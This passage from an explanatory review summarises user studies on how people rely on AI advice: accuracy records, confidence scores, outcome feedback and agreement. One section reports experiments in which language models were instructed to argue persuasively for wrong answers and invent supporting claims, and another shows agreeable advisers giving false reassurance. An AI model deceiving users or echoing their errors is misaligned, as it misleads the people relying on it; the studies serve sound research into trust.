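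Neither the accuracy figure nor the analogies significantly changed how much people relied on the system. Final decisions were right 54% of the time with advice alone, 55% with the figure and 48% with an analogy, which was significantly lower. The system was right in seven of the ten cases, so people in every group would have done better by always following it.

The analogies did change some opinions. People found the weather and vaccine comparisons more useful than the one about trains, and those who knew more about the subject of their analogy felt they understood the system better. One participant had no experience of French trains, and another thought weather forecasts were usually wrong. A second study, in which 248 people each saw several analogies, also found that the analogies did not lead to appropriate reliance.

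He and colleagues suspect that people followed the system too little because they overestimated their own ability. In a pilot study without advice, people were right only 43% of the time, but the main study did not measure what participants thought of their own ability. A simpler explanation for why the 75% figure had no effect is that it may be close to what people assume anyway. In the speed-dating experiment, figures of 60% and 70% had no more influence than giving no figure.

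If people misjudge themselves, showing them their own results should help. Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues, in *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, asked people to run a bread shop, deciding each day how many loaves to order. For 30 rounds, participants made their own estimate, saw an AI system's recommendation and chose between the two. Demand varied at random, so even the best possible order often looked wrong by the end of the day. One group could see the AI's total earnings so far beside their own, and luck affects these totals less than it affects a single day's result.

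The earnings group rated its trust in the AI at 4.8 out of 7, compared with 4.1 in the group that saw only the recommendations. But it followed the recommendations 48% of the time, not significantly more than the other group's 45%. Participants would have earned about 10% more on average by always following the AI, and only one in twelve beat it. The researchers recruited most of the earnings group in September 2022 and the other groups in May, so the difference in trust may partly reflect who took part. They do not report whether the display raised profits.

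The earnings group used the AI more as the rounds went on, relative to the group that saw only recommendations. So did a group that got an explanation of the AI's purpose, so it is hard to attribute the increase to the earnings display in particular. Explaining step by step how the AI calculated its orders seemed to backfire. Altintas and colleagues think the explanation convinced people they could do the calculation better themselves.

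The screen in the speed-dating experiment is the most encouraging example of showing people both scores. The model was more accurate than nearly all the participants, so following it more often probably improved their answers, although Yin and colleagues measured how often people followed it rather than how often they were right. After the screen, people in every group still kept their own answer in more than 40% of disagreements on average. Neither this experiment nor the bread shop experiment included a group that saw only the AI's results, so we can't tell how much showing users their own results added.

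Arithmetic strongly supports breaking a record down by type of error, but these experiments do not test the practice directly. The closest is in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, by Harris, Capiola and colleagues, in which 130 people checked a model that sorted pictures of cats and dogs. The model got five of every 15 pictures wrong and marked all five as low-confidence. Half the participants saw errors on cats and dogs, while the other half saw errors on animals such as squirrels, which the model had never learned to recognize.

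Both groups rated the model's performance about equally and were equally willing to rely on it. People who saw it fail on unfamiliar animals felt they understood it better and made their corrections faster, but they corrected fewer of its errors. The experiment varied the errors, not how a record displayed them, but it suggests that a clearer sense of where a system fails does not necessarily help people catch its failures.

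### Who keeps the record

The user often has to decide whether each answer was right. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) tested whether this work affects people's opinion of a system. They showed 153 people 90 pictures in which a system had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. Everyone marked whether the system had got each picture right. Half the participants also had to fix the errors by deleting and drawing boxes, and they believed the system would learn from their corrections.

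The system made 18 errors in all. Over three rounds, its accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, stayed at 80%, or fell from 90% to 70%, depending on the group. People who corrected the system's errors judged it less accurate and trusted it less than people who didn't, whether it got better, stayed the same or got worse. The researchers had expected people who made corrections to trust a system that then improved. Corrections probably lowered trust because fixing an error takes longer than noticing one, so people remember the error better.

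In July 2026, the same researchers published a larger set of experiments, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*. They repeated the face task with a constant accuracy of 80% and separately varied whether people made corrections and whether they believed the system was learning. That belief made no difference. People who made corrections thought the system had changed for the worse more than the others did, but their estimates of its accuracy were only borderline significantly lower (p = 0.050), and their trust was not significantly lower. The data for two of the four groups came from the 2020 experiment, so this is weak independent confirmation.

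The other two experiments, with 144 and 94 people, used a system that classified textbook passages as history or computer science and listed the five words that influenced it most. Some participants corrected the list of words, some corrected only the subject, and some gave no feedback. Perceived accuracy and trust did not detectably differ between these groups. Honeycutt and colleagues conclude that making corrections lowers people's opinion of a system when there is one right answer, such as where a face is, but not when the answer is partly a matter of opinion, such as which words matter most.

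That is plausible, but the experiments did not vary subjectivity alone. Unlike the face system, the text system also explained its answers, and whether a passage came from a history book was a matter of fact.

With accuracy fixed at 80%, people thought the face system was getting worse and the text system was getting better, whether or not they made corrections. They thought this even though they had just marked the answers themselves. A written count of both right and wrong answers would have avoided this drift. Accuracy can't be calculated from a log of errors alone, and someone who spends all day fixing those errors is probably not the best judge of it either.

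### What a usable record should contain

The experiments support some parts of a good record better than others. In the table, "tested" means that researchers have measured how people respond, whether or not people's decisions improved.

| Content | Reason | Support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on recent real cases, beside the figure from earlier tests | Test cases may differ from the user's cases | Tested: people respond to both, and strongly to what they observe (Yin and colleagues; Rechkemmer and Yin) |
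| The user's own results on the same cases | Following a system makes sense only if it does better than the alternative | Partly tested: people followed or trusted the AI more, but no experiment isolated the effect (Yin and colleagues; Altintas and colleagues) |
| The number of cases | 16 out of 20 proves less than 160 out of 200 | Inferred |
| Misses and false alarms, counted separately | They do different amounts of harm | Inferred |
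| The number of real positives, and how many alarms were real | The meaning of an alarm depends on the base rate | Inferred for AI records |
| The score from always giving the most common answer | It exposes a tool that detects nothing | Inferred |
| The system's version, the dates and the kinds of cases | Systems and their work change | Inferred |
| Who scored the answers, and how | Correcting errors may make a system seem worse | Inferred from experiments on corrections |

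Analogies led to slightly worse decisions than a plain figure in the one setting where He and colleagues compared the two, so they are not recommended here. Counts are a better way to make accuracy figures understandable. Von Felten and colleagues cite research in which grids of small icons reduced base-rate neglect and improved judgments of medical risk, though that research was not about AI records.

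For the second screening tool, a doctor's record might read: "Among your last 1,000 patients, 50 were sick. The tool found 40 of them and raised 95 false alarms. Before seeing its advice, you found 30 and raised 110." This takes little longer to read than "89.5% accurate", and it shows that the tool is better than the doctor at both finding the sick and clearing the healthy. To produce it, someone must record the doctor's judgment before the advice appears and later find out which of the 1,000 patients were really sick, including those whom both the doctor and the tool had cleared.

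## From average accuracy to the single case

A user can have a long, up-to-date record of a system, fully accept it, and still not know whether to trust the next answer. An overall accuracy figure is the same for every case, so on its own it can only justify following the system always or never. To decide case by case, the user needs information that varies between cases, such as a confidence score or a separate record for each type of question.

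### The same reliance, better placed

The system described earlier is right on 95% of routine questions, which make up two-thirds of its work, and on 50% of unusual ones. Suppose the user is right on 70% of each kind. The table shows how many of 300 questions, 200 routine and 100 unusual, the user can expect to get right.

| When the user follows the system | Right answers | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
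| Never | 210 | 70% |
| On a random two-thirds of questions | 230 | 77% |
| Always | 240 | 80% |
| Only on routine questions | 260 | 87% |

A user who follows the system only on routine questions relies on it just as often as one who follows it on a random two-thirds of questions, but gets 30 more right. A user can't get this result from the overall record, which shows only that the system is right 80% of the time and the user 70%. The best strategy based on that record is to always follow the system.

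The user also has to recognize which questions are unusual. If they sort 80% of questions correctly, their accuracy falls from 87% to 82%. If they sort fewer than about 71% correctly, they would be more accurate if they followed the system every time.

Accuracy could be higher than 87%. If the user's errors are independent of the system's, at least one of them is right on 282 of the 300 questions, or 94%. To reach 94%, the user would need more than a record by type, because they would have to know who was right in every disagreement.

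### Why more trust brought only slightly better decisions

Outcome feedback might teach people when to follow a system, because it shows them individual successes and failures. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 800 and 711 people (*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, 2024). Participants estimated the chance that each of 12 speed-dating couples would want a second date. They then went through the couples again, saw a model's estimate for each one, and revised their own. The model was right about 79% of the time. Some participants learned after each revision what the couple had decided. Some saw a chart of the factors behind the model's estimates in general or its estimate for that couple.

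Feedback raised the weight of advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The charts raised it about half as much in the first experiment and had no clear effect in the second. But feedback reduced people's errors by only about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment, and by an amount too small to distinguish from zero in the second. The charts had no detectable effect on errors in either experiment.

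Part of the explanation is arithmetic. In the example above, the system is 10 percentage points more accurate than the user, so following it on an extra 10% of questions, chosen at random, raises accuracy by one point. A large increase in trust therefore brings a small gain unless people also learn which of the system's answers to trust.

Feedback also made people's reactions more extreme. It raised the share of revisions that overshot the model's estimate from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved away from it from 3% to 7%. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, illustrates overshooting with a user who starts at 25%, sees the model's estimate of 50%, and moves to 75%, which gives the advice a weight of 2. People who received feedback made more very accurate forecasts than the others but also more very inaccurate ones, and the two effects partly canceled out.

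Overshooting can be right, since a model may be too cautious. In a curve that Ahn and colleagues fitted to their data, the benefit of advice peaks at a weight of about 2. However, their main measure was absolute error, which favors extreme forecasts. As a check, they also measured squared error, which determined participants' bonuses. If an event has a 60% chance of happening, raising the forecast from 60% to 100% lowers the average absolute error from 0.48 to 0.40 but raises the average squared error from 0.24 to 0.40.

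Seeing the outcomes may have encouraged extreme forecasts. Every couple either wanted a second date or didn't, and people who keep seeing yes-or-no outcomes may move their forecasts toward 0% or 100%, much as Niu and Harvey's participants imitated the ups and downs of real inflation.

People who received feedback also gave the model's next estimate less weight when following it had just made their forecast worse, and their next error tended to be larger. They were mostly reacting to noise, because one couple's decision is little help in predicting the next couple's.

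### Learning what a confidence score means

Unlike an overall record, a confidence score gives people information about the individual case. But many systems are overconfident or underconfident, so users have to learn how accurate the system tends to be at a given score. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether they can.

In one study, 200 people watched a one-second animation of colored dots, then saw an AI system's answer about which color had the most dots and its confidence, rounded to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the answer was right and immediately learned whether they had judged correctly. Each person did this 50 times. The colors had equal numbers of dots, so people could not check the answer themselves and could use only the confidence score to judge it.

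The system was right half the time in all four groups, but the meaning of its confidence scores differed between groups. In the standard group, it was best to accept answers with confidence above 50%. The best cutoff was 75% for the overconfident system and 25% for the underconfident one. In the last group, the scores were reversed, so low confidence suggested a right answer.

| Confidence scores | Right judgments, first 10 trials | Right judgments, last 10 trials |
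| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

This is impressive learning for an experiment that took about nine minutes, but the scores were unusually informative. The distributions that Li and Steyvers describe imply that the overconfident system was right about 95% of the time when it displayed 80%, but only about a quarter of the time when it displayed 70%. A participant who found the cutoff could therefore get nearly everything right.

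### One update, step by step

Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a formula that works in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. The log-odds of 50% are 0, and those of 70% are about 0.85. If *c* is the system's stated confidence and *v* is the chance that the person gives the answer of being right, then

log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*)).

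Baseline trust, *b*, shifts every judgment up or down, and *w* is sensitivity to the confidence score. Someone with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 takes every score at face value, someone with *w* = 0 ignores the scores, and someone with a negative *w* treats high confidence as a bad sign. On average, participants started with *b* = 0.60 and *w* = 0.69, so they judged an answer with 50% confidence to be about 65% likely to be right.

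After each answer, the person adjusts both numbers by the delta rule from the ship experiments. If *g* is 1 when the system was right and 0 when it was wrong, then

new *b* = *b* + *α* × (*g* − *v*)

new *w* = *w* + *β* × (*g* − *v*) × log(*c* / (1 − *c*)).

The learning rates *α* and *β* can differ between right and wrong answers. With the overconfident system, *α* averaged 0.46 and *β* averaged 0.05 after a wrong answer.

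Suppose a new participant sees an answer with 70% confidence. The formula gives 0.60 + 0.69 × 0.85, or about 1.19, which means the participant gives the answer a 77% chance of being right. The answer turns out to be wrong, so *g* − *v* is −0.77. Baseline trust falls to 0.60 − 0.46 × 0.77, or about 0.25. Sensitivity falls only slightly, from 0.69 to about 0.66. If another answer has 70% confidence, the participant would now give it a 69% chance of being right, down from 77%. For an answer with 50% confidence, the chance would fall from 65% to 56%.

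After 50 trials with the overconfident system, baseline trust had fallen to −1.9 on average. At that level, when the system reports 50% confidence, a person thinks the answer has only about a 13% chance of being right. Sensitivity had risen to between 2.7 and 2.9 in every group except the one with reversed scores, so people in those groups had also learned to distinguish more sharply between high and low scores.

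The people shown reversed confidence scores split into learners and non-learners. Li and Steyvers counted people as non-learners if they judged no more than 60% of the last 20 answers correctly. Non-learners made up 44% of this group and less than 15% of each of the others. Successful learners ended with a sensitivity of −2.15, while non-learners ended at almost zero. The non-learners had apparently stopped treating high confidence as a good sign but had not learned that it was a bad one.

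The experiment isolates a skill that real users need but rarely use alone. A doctor who sees a diagnosis with 70% confidence also has an opinion about the patient, and has to weigh the two. Having that opinion could help the doctor catch some of the system's errors, or it could distract the doctor from learning what the scores mean. The doctor is also unlikely to learn the correct diagnosis within seconds for 50 cases in a row.

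### Correcting the scores before users see them

Software can do this learning for the user. With a record of past confidence scores and outcomes, a developer can estimate *b* and *w* and display the corrected chance *v* instead of the raw score. Users of the system with reversed scores would then not have had to learn to reinterpret them.

This correction can make scores better calibrated, but it adds no new information. As long as *w* is positive, it keeps answers in the same order, from most to least doubtful. If a system is just as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, no correction of this kind will help users tell them apart.

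In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues report a large benefit from well-calibrated confidence scores. They had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI system that expressed high, medium or low confidence. The advice was right half the time, whereas people in a pilot study solved only about 26% of the puzzles alone. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles where the system's confidence was "calibrated" and by 2 points where it was "miscalibrated".

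These labels are misleading. The researchers called confidence calibrated when the system was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated when it was the other way around. In the usual sense, a calibrated system is still wrong about one time in ten when it is 90% confident. The experiment compared scores that were always higher for right answers with scores that were always higher for wrong ones, so much of the difference is due to discrimination, which is how well scores separate right answers from wrong ones. The two sets also contained different puzzles, and everyone saw them in the same order.

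Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) made a cleaner comparison in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. In their first experiment, 126 people decided whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. The AI system was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Participants judged ten practice photos and then 30 more, and they never learned the right answers.

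The system's advice improved people's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when its confidence matched its own accuracy, 7.2 when it was overconfident and 6.5 when it was underconfident. People got about 65% of such photos right without help, so those with the calibrated system probably ended up near 77%, which is better than either they or the system could do alone. People followed the overconfident system too readily and the underconfident one too reluctantly. Only about a quarter of those with the overconfident system realized it was overconfident.

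The second experiment, with another 126 people, tested whether a warning would help. Before the ten practice photos, participants read whether their system was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They then learned the right answer after each photo and the system's accuracy at the end. This time, about three-quarters of people with a miscalibrated system recognized the problem, but accuracy did not rise significantly more than in the first experiment. It rose by 8.0 points with the overconfident system and 7.0 with the underconfident one.

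People had started to distrust the system's answers as well as its confidence scores, although the answers were as accurate as before. With the overconfident system, they followed wrong advice less often but also rejected right advice more often. The warning may have overstated the problem, because its example was a system that reports 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the actual one. But that can't explain why trust also fell for the underconfident system, whose warning gave people a reason to trust the answers more than the scores suggested.

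People learned quickly in the dot experiment, but that task was much easier. A system that is 80% accurate will get seven or fewer answers right out of ten about a third of the time, so people can't tell from ten practice photos that a confidence of 80% is 10 points too high. Li and Steyvers gave people 50 trials and a cutoff that separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. Where developers have enough outcomes to correct the scores, doing so looks better than warning users that the scores are off.

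Accurate scores help only if they affect decisions. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 100 students ten difficult visual puzzles, with AI predictions that were right on six of them. Students who saw both the prediction and the probability the system gave each possible answer got 60.5% right, about the same as students who saw only the prediction.

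The researchers then calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5% if software had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top probability was far enough above the next one, and had otherwise kept the student's answer. The students had therefore not made full use of the probabilities. The size of the gain is very uncertain because the calculation was done after the fact, with data from only 20 students and ten puzzles.

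In a second task with law-school admission questions, the language model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, and showing students these probabilities didn't help either. But students who read the model's written explanations got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answers. Ahn and colleagues found no such benefit, but their explanations were charts of influential factors, which give readers little to check. Readers can sometimes spot a mistake in a written argument about a logic question. Even so, students corrected fewer than half of the model's errors.

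### Records for each type of case

In the example with routine and unusual questions, a record broken down by question type shows users what the overall figure leaves out. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to this with 272 people. After ten practice cases, participants judged whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. They learned after every case whether they had been right. The AI system was right on 32 of the 40.

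To find where the system tended to fail, the researchers trained a decision tree on its past results, which sorted cases into groups using a series of simple questions, such as about age or education. One group of participants saw the system's accuracy "for similar individuals" next to each prediction, along with its overall accuracy of 80%. Other groups saw the prediction alone, with the overall figure, or with a confidence score.

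| Information | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |
| Prediction and confidence score | 82.5% |

Only the two groups with information about the individual case did significantly better than people with no AI. That fits the arithmetic, but they got about 33 cases right, only one more than the system would have got on its own.

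This was partly due to the information itself. Behzad and colleagues chose the cases so that the figure was below 80% for half of the system's eight errors and above 80% for the other half. People followed the system less when the figure was low, which was a useful warning, and more when it was high, which was falsely reassuring. They responded sensibly to a record that was often wrong about individual cases. The decision tree could tell the system's right answers from its wrong ones only 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

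Records can also describe a system's weaknesses in words. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) reports experiments in which people who read descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail made more accurate decisions. Part of the improvement came from overriding the system in those cases, though this effect was inconsistent. People also relied on the system more in other cases. Extra confidence was an unwanted side effect of the lecture in the art experiment described earlier, but here it can be justified, because the system in the example is right 95% of the time once a user sets the unusual questions aside.

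### Which weaknesses are worth teaching

People can remember only a few rules, so someone has to choose which ones. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, propose two measures for this. Coverage is the share of all the system's errors that fall in a given type of case. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers of that type divided by the number of right ones. In the example, the system gives 50 wrong and 50 right answers on unusual questions and makes 10 errors on routine ones, so the unusual type has a coverage of 50/60, or 83%, and an error ratio of 50/50, or 1.

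Stringham and colleagues treat an error ratio of 0.5 or more as worth teaching. A better threshold for a particular user is that user's own error ratio. Someone who is right 70% of the time has a ratio of 30/70, or 0.43, and should stop following the system on any type of question where the system's ratio is higher. Someone who is right only half the time should follow the system unless its ratio exceeds 1.

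Real systems may not have a weakness as obvious as the one in the example. The researchers sorted 4,900 school mathematics problems by the skill each required. For GPT-3.5-turbo, an early language model, five skills passed their threshold and accounted for 38% of its errors. For the later GPT-4o, only one skill did, and it accounted for 11%. Both models are now old, but the results show that even a perfectly remembered list of weak skills can leave most errors unexplained.

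Finding the weaknesses automatically is also difficult. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, built software that searches for groups of cases in which people rely on an AI system wrongly. A language model describes each group, and users learn the descriptions as rules before they start work. According to Stringham and colleagues, this training improved people's accuracy in a task with images but not in one with exam questions. When they tried the same search method on language-model errors with known patterns, it did not reliably find them.

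In a user study by Stringham and colleagues, teaching people the patterns helped them predict when a language model would be wrong, but did not make their final answers more accurate. One reason they suggest is that people may rightly distrust an answer but be unable to find a better one. If the user in the example were right on only half of the unusual questions, knowing that the system is weak there would not make the user's answers more accurate.

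### Software that decides when to advise

If people struggle to apply a detailed record, software can apply it for them, most simply by showing the system's advice only where it is likely to help. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, built an algorithm that learns when to give advice and tested it in a large experiment. People who received advice only at those times made significantly better decisions than those who received it every time. In the example, if the software hid the system's answers to unusual questions, a user who followed the remaining advice would reach 87% accuracy without having to recognize which questions were unusual.

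If a system's advice is hidden, users miss a correction when they are wrong and the system is right, but showing the advice can mislead them. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, the kind a company might pass to human reviewers. Showing people the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points when the model's answer was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy did not improve significantly, and they adopted the wrong answer more often than not. Reviewers whose job is to catch the model's errors might do better to answer before seeing its suggestions.

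A more ambitious approach is to learn from each outcome whom to trust. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) uses a contextual bandit, a program that repeatedly chooses among options, observes the reward, and learns which option works best in which circumstances. The bandit estimates the best decision from the details of the case, the person's opinion, and the AI's opinion. It then marks each opinion as one to trust or not, depending on whether it matches that estimate.

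They tested it on data from three earlier experiments. Decisions based on its recommendations would have earned 10% to 38% more than the original participants' decisions did. No live users saw the recommendations, so the test doesn't show whether people would follow them. A user who doesn't know when to trust an AI system may also not know when to trust a second program that judges it. The second program would need a track record of its own.

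Henrique and Santos also propose measuring how badly calibrated people's trust is by the reward they lose compared with the best possible decisions. This is easy to calculate once the outcomes are known, but it has a built-in outcome bias. A user who sensibly follows the system on a routine question will still seem to have misplaced their trust the one time in 20 when the system is wrong.

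## What people do when they never learn the outcome

Most of the learning described so far depends on people finding out whether the system was right, and often they never do. People tend to consult AI systems about things they don't know, and many questions about history, politics or relationships never get a definite answer. In the most direct experiments on this problem, people who received no outcomes relied about as much on a system that was always wrong as on one that was always right. People can do better under some conditions, but conversations with a fluent chatbot often don't meet those conditions.

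### Wrong four times in a row

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with the same basic design. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. One question was whether a billiard ball or a scaled-down Earth of the same size would be smoother. The researchers chose hard questions, and participants got only about half of them right. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message, usually for a minute or so, and gave a final answer. In the first two experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, a language model that OpenAI has since retired. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up.

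In the first four conversations, the adviser built a track record by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. On the fifth question, which the participant felt unsure about, the adviser always argued against the participant's answer. The 123 students in the first experiment learned the right answer after each conversation, but the 128 students in the second did not. The table shows how many switched to the adviser's answer on the fifth question.

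| Adviser's first four answers | With feedback | Without feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All right | 95% | 90% |
| Half right | 80% | 88% |
| All wrong | 61% | 89% |

With feedback, the record clearly mattered, but 61% of people still followed an adviser they had just seen fail four times out of four. People this unsure of their own answers would switch about 40% of the time by chance. Following the adviser may have been reasonable. Someone might expect a chatbot to be right 90% of the time and hold that belief as firmly as if it came from ten cases. By the formula the clerk used for invoices, four errors should lower that estimate to 9/14, or 64%. Participants' confidence in their own answer to the fifth question corresponded to about a 60% chance of being right, slightly below the adviser's 64%. But they rated this adviser's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, so some probably followed advice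 they did not trust.

A perfect record also made a later error more convincing. In the first experiment, 24 people had an adviser that was right four times and then argued for a wrong answer, which 96% of them accepted.

Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference to what people did. But when they rated how often the adviser had said something incorrect, on a scale from 1 to 7, they gave the always-wrong adviser 4.0 and the always-right one 3.0. They seem to have been slightly suspicious of the always-wrong adviser but not to have acted on it.

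### A randomized test, with conversations and hints

The first two experiments took place at different times, so the students in them may have differed. Also, about 90% of people in every group followed the advice, which left little room for a good record to increase that share. The third experiment addressed both problems. It randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not, and to have an adviser that was always right or always wrong on the first four questions. The last question was now the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so following the advice meant giving up a correct answer.

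About half the students had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint, supposedly from an experimental AI assistant, that stated which answer was correct. The table again shows how many people switched on the last question.

| First four answers | Conversation, feedback | Conversation, no feedback | Hint, feedback | Hint, no feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All right | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
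| All wrong | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

People who had conversations followed the accurate adviser 46 percentage points more often than the inaccurate one when they received feedback. Without feedback, they followed the inaccurate adviser slightly more often, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two groups without feedback included only 97 people in total, so the accurate adviser could still have a true advantage of about 10 points, but not one close to 46.

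Hints persuaded fewer people than conversations did, but feedback mattered in much the same way with both. Jones and colleagues had predicted that people would learn more about an adviser's reliability from a conversation than from a hint, but their main measure showed no clear sign of this. People apparently learned whether an adviser's answer was a useful clue, and this depended more on knowing the right answer than on hearing the argument.

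### Human advisers

The fourth experiment compared a newer model, GPT-5, with human advisers. The 263 people who received advice were American adults recruited online, and all got feedback. Some talked to the model and others to another participant. The researchers had told both kinds of adviser to argue for a particular answer. The adviser was right on either all or half of the first four questions.

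On the last question, 90% of people followed the model when it had a perfect record, compared with 55% when it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

One likely reason is that the human advisers often argued badly even when they were right. When assigned a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the model. One claimed that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". A listener who learns that such an adviser's answer was correct may still have little reason to believe the next explanation. A general preference for machines probably doesn't explain the result, because the researchers did not say who the adviser was, and people paired with a human did no better than chance at guessing whether they were talking to an AI.

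When the model disagreed with people in the first conversation, 83% adopted its answer, compared with 50% when the adviser was human. A perfect record could not raise that figure much, while a mixed record lowered it a lot. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these systems mostly starts high and falls when people see evidence of errors.

In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022) also found that feedback reduced reliance. Participants predicted whether criminal defendants would be arrested again, using a model that was right about two-thirds of the time. But in the speed-dating experiments by Ahn and colleagues, feedback on a model that was right 79% of the time increased reliance. These results are compatible if people start with a general expectation of AI that feedback then raises or lowers. Without feedback, they would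 stay near that expectation, which does little harm when the system is very accurate but a lot when it isn't.

### Limits of these experiments

Several features of the experiments could exaggerate the problem. All the participants who got no feedback were students at one American university, because everyone in the fourth experiment got feedback. Participants earned nothing extra for right answers. They had five short conversations in one session, whereas a regular user may have hundreds over several months and notice things they would miss in five.

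The advisers were also unlike most real systems because they were wrong every time and had been instructed to argue for false answers. Without that instruction, a mistaken model would argue less forcefully. But it might be more convincing, since Jones and colleagues suspect that models argue best for answers they were already likely to give.

The most important limit is that the design removed clues people might normally use. Participants had been very sure of their answers to the first four questions, but only two of those answers were right. The always-right adviser and the always-wrong one therefore each agreed with them twice and disagreed twice. Participants couldn't tell the advisers apart by counting agreements, even though they felt certain of their own answers. They could judge only the quality of the arguments. The experiments show that this was not enough, but they can't show what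 people do when other clues are available.

### Agreement as a stand-in for accuracy

People who never learn whether a system was right can still judge it by how often it agrees with them. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) tested how this agreement affects reliance on a model, using the speed-dating task. A pilot study identified dates on which people felt sure of their predictions. Without learning any outcomes, 301 new participants then judged 20 of these dates with a model's help, followed by ten dates that people typically felt unsure about.

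On the first 20 dates, the model matched the most common human prediction 40%, 70% or 100% of the time, depending on the group. It was right on 14 of the 20 in every group. All groups saw identical predictions on the last ten dates, so any difference in how much they relied on the model had to come from their experience with the first 20.

People relied more on the model when it had agreed with them more often. When they disagreed with it on the last ten dates, the high-agreement group switched to its answer more often than the low-agreement group, by about half a standard deviation. They did so whether the model was right or wrong. The high-agreement group also thought the model was more accurate, more competent and easier to understand.

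The high-agreement model was the less useful of the two. Most people were wrong on six of the 20 dates, and this model made the same six errors, so it could never correct them. The low-agreement model was right on those six dates and wrong on others. If someone had made the most common prediction for each date, at least one of them and the low-agreement model would have been right on each of the 20 dates. With the high-agreement model, this would have been true of only 14.

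In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told 466 people, after 20 dates, that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. From then on, people's reliance followed the accuracy figure, and how often the model had agreed with them no longer had a clear effect of its own. Among people told that the model was 80% accurate, those it had often contradicted relied on it slightly more, if anything.

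People who know a model's accuracy can learn something about their own from how often they disagree with it. If a model is right on 80% of two-choice questions and agrees with a user on 80% of them, the user must have been right on at least 60%. If it agrees on only 50%, the user can have been right on at most 70%. When people don't know the model's accuracy, they tend to blame the model for frequent disagreement.

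### Rewarding a system that shares the user's errors

The same problem arises with human advice. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, showed people two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds and asked which contained more. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 70% of the time. Participants then heard recorded advice from four invented advisers. The second experiment, with 46 people, separately varied how accurate the advisers were and how often they agreed with the participant. The table shows what two of these advisers would do over 100 questions.

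| Over 100 questions | Accurate adviser | Agreeable adviser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agrees when the person is right (70 questions) | 55 | 55 |
| Agrees when the person is wrong (30 questions) | 5 | 25 |
| Total agreements | 60 | 80 |
| Adviser's right answers | 80 | 60 |

Both advisers agree equally often with the person's right answers. They differ only when the person is wrong, where the accurate adviser corrects most of the errors and the agreeable one repeats most of them. Someone who counts agreements will prefer the agreeable adviser, but switching to its answer in every disagreement would lower their accuracy from 70% to 60%. Doing the same with the accurate adviser would raise it to 80%.

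People who got no feedback said they trusted advisers more when the advisers agreed with them, and the advisers' accuracy showed no effect on this stated trust. Accuracy did affect how far the advice moved their answers, but agreement affected it more. When people got feedback, accuracy influenced their trust more than agreement did, though agreement still raised it somewhat.

The agreeable adviser also offers false reassurance, because its agreement is no reason to feel more certain of an answer. When the accurate adviser agrees with a person, the person is right in 55 of 60 cases, or 92%. When the agreeable adviser agrees, the person is right in 55 of 80 cases, or 69%, which is no better than working alone.

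Fogliato and colleagues found signs of this unearned confidence. Their 493 participants used a model that agreed with them on one, five or nine of ten hard cases. More agreement made people more confident in their own predictions, but only when they received no feedback.

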